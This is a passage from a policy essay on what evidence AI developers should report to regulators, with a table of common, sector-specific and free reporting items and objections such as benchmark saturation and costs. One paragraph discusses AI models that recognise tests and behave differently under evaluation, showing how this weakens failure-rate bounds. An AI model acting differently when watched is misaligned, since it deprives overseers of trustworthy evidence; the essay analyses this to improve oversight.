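The remaining item is a list of changes that void the evidence. Without one, the official can assume that any change voids it, and a company that updates its software every week could then need new evidence every week. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Alder might say that its results expire after a year, or sooner if it replaces the underlying model or starts selling to hospitals. An authority would still have to judge whether those terms were too lenient.

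These substitutes penalize companies that stay silent, as the unravelling argument requires, but an official can apply them consistently only if every company has to answer the same questions.

### What to fix for everyone, for a sector, or not at all

| Item | Common to all AI systems | Set by sector | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | Name, date and version of each main part | Which parts count | How the company numbers its versions |
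| Use and claim | The intended use and a claim that a test could refute | Harms that the claims must cover | Additional claims |
| Tests run | A dated list with every result, including failures | Any compulsory test | All other tests |
| Conditions and effort | Data, settings, attempts, tools and safeguards | Realistic test populations; minimum effort to elicit dangerous abilities | Extra conditions |
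| Sample and uncertainty | Trials, failures and how the trials relate | The smallest acceptable sample | Further statistical analysis |
| Threshold | The figure and the date the company set it | The figure itself, where experts and lawmakers can agree on one | A stricter internal limit |
| Tester | Who tested, who paid and what access they had | When an outside test is compulsory | Extra reviewers |
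| Known gaps | Untested risks and known faults | Hazards that every company must address | How to present them |
| Changes that void the evidence | A list of changes and an expiry date | The longest permitted period | How the company monitors changes |

The common column lists what the evidence must contain and leaves the test method and the pass threshold open. A common format would save officials time, but they could make the same judgments from nine clear answers in any order.

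A sector profile for hiring software could require selection rates and missed qualified candidates to be reported separately for men and women. Alder and Birch would then have submitted the same four figures about their 400 applicants. An official would have seen that the products performed identically, even without agreement on which figure best represents fairness. NIST's profiles could include this requirement, and STREAM could serve as the profile for chemical and biological tests.

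Energy use, one of the manifest's three subjects, fails the removal test for most risk judgments. An official doesn't need it to decide whether hiring software is fair, for example, though it may matter for environmental policy.

One file could also satisfy several laws. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from a think tank, offers developers a single format for reporting the risks of models they use internally. The format is meant to satisfy California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice, so developers would not have to write a separate report for each.

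### Objections to common evidence

AI tests can become outdated within months. Suppose a regulation requires a test on which the best model scores 5 percent, and a year later every leading model scores above 95 percent. Developers would still have to run the test, even though it could hardly distinguish one leading model from another.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models soon score near the maximum on public benchmarks for biological risk. Such benchmarks made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. An easy test can help rule out a danger when models score low, but it doesn't establish how dangerous they are once they score high.

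This is a strong objection to writing a test method or a pass threshold into law. It hardly applies to requiring developers to report the version, the conditions and the number of trials, because those facts remain necessary when a developer switches to a harder test. The reporting form would also need regular revision, because some details will become outdated. For example, the number of trials is easy to state for a multiple-choice test but much harder to state for a team of AI agents that works for days.

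Developers can also train a model to do well on a known test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, forbids companies to train on its questions and gives them only summary scores, so that they can't target particular tasks. This protects the test, but it also means the companies can't publish a full account of it. SecureBio partly addresses this by publishing its own report or statement where disclosure is appropriate. An authority that kept a compulsory test secret would face the same conflict, since outsiders couldn't check the questions for mistakes.

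Companies can also game a reporting form, as they did when they filled in the EU's training-data summary with empty phrases. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they would ask what experience the people who wrote the test questions had and whether anyone independent had reviewed the answers, instead of asking how the developer made its test. A company can still lie, but specific questions are harder to answer with empty phrases.

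A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test is a more serious problem, because it undermines private tests as much as common ones. If a system passes 2,000 trials without a failure but recognizes 95 percent of them as tests, only the other 100 show how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.15 percent to 3 percent. In practice, nobody may know how many tests the system recognized. The reporting framework behind *Evaluation Cards* includes "contamination, gaming & awareness", so it would at least prompt developers to describe what they checked. Officials would still need incident reports and other evidence from real use.

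Early standards may favour established companies. Wasi and colleagues support common standards but warn that incumbents can capture them or tie them to their own software. A compulsory test would be especially vulnerable, because a large developer could steer the committee towards tasks that suit its products. The developer would gain much less from a rule that everyone must report the number of trials, unless the reporting format required its software.

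Small companies may also struggle with the amount of testing. If a sector required 95 percent confidence that serious errors occurred in fewer than one case in 1,000, a company would need to test about 3,000 cases and find no serious errors. At five minutes of expert checking per case, that would take 250 hours, regardless of the company's size. Reporting how many cases it had already tested would take a few minutes, provided it had kept records.

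Reporting rules can become expensive if they require new research. In one of the model answers from McCaslin and colleagues, 15 experts take a test for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, so that readers can compare the AI with people. That could cost up to $24,000 before bonuses. STREAM lets developers explain why they have no human comparison, and developers of less advanced models can use a leading model as the comparison instead. A general minimum should allow similar exceptions. For compulsory tests, companies in a sector could share the cost of a common set of cases, but the more widely they share the cases, the easier it becomes to train AI on them.
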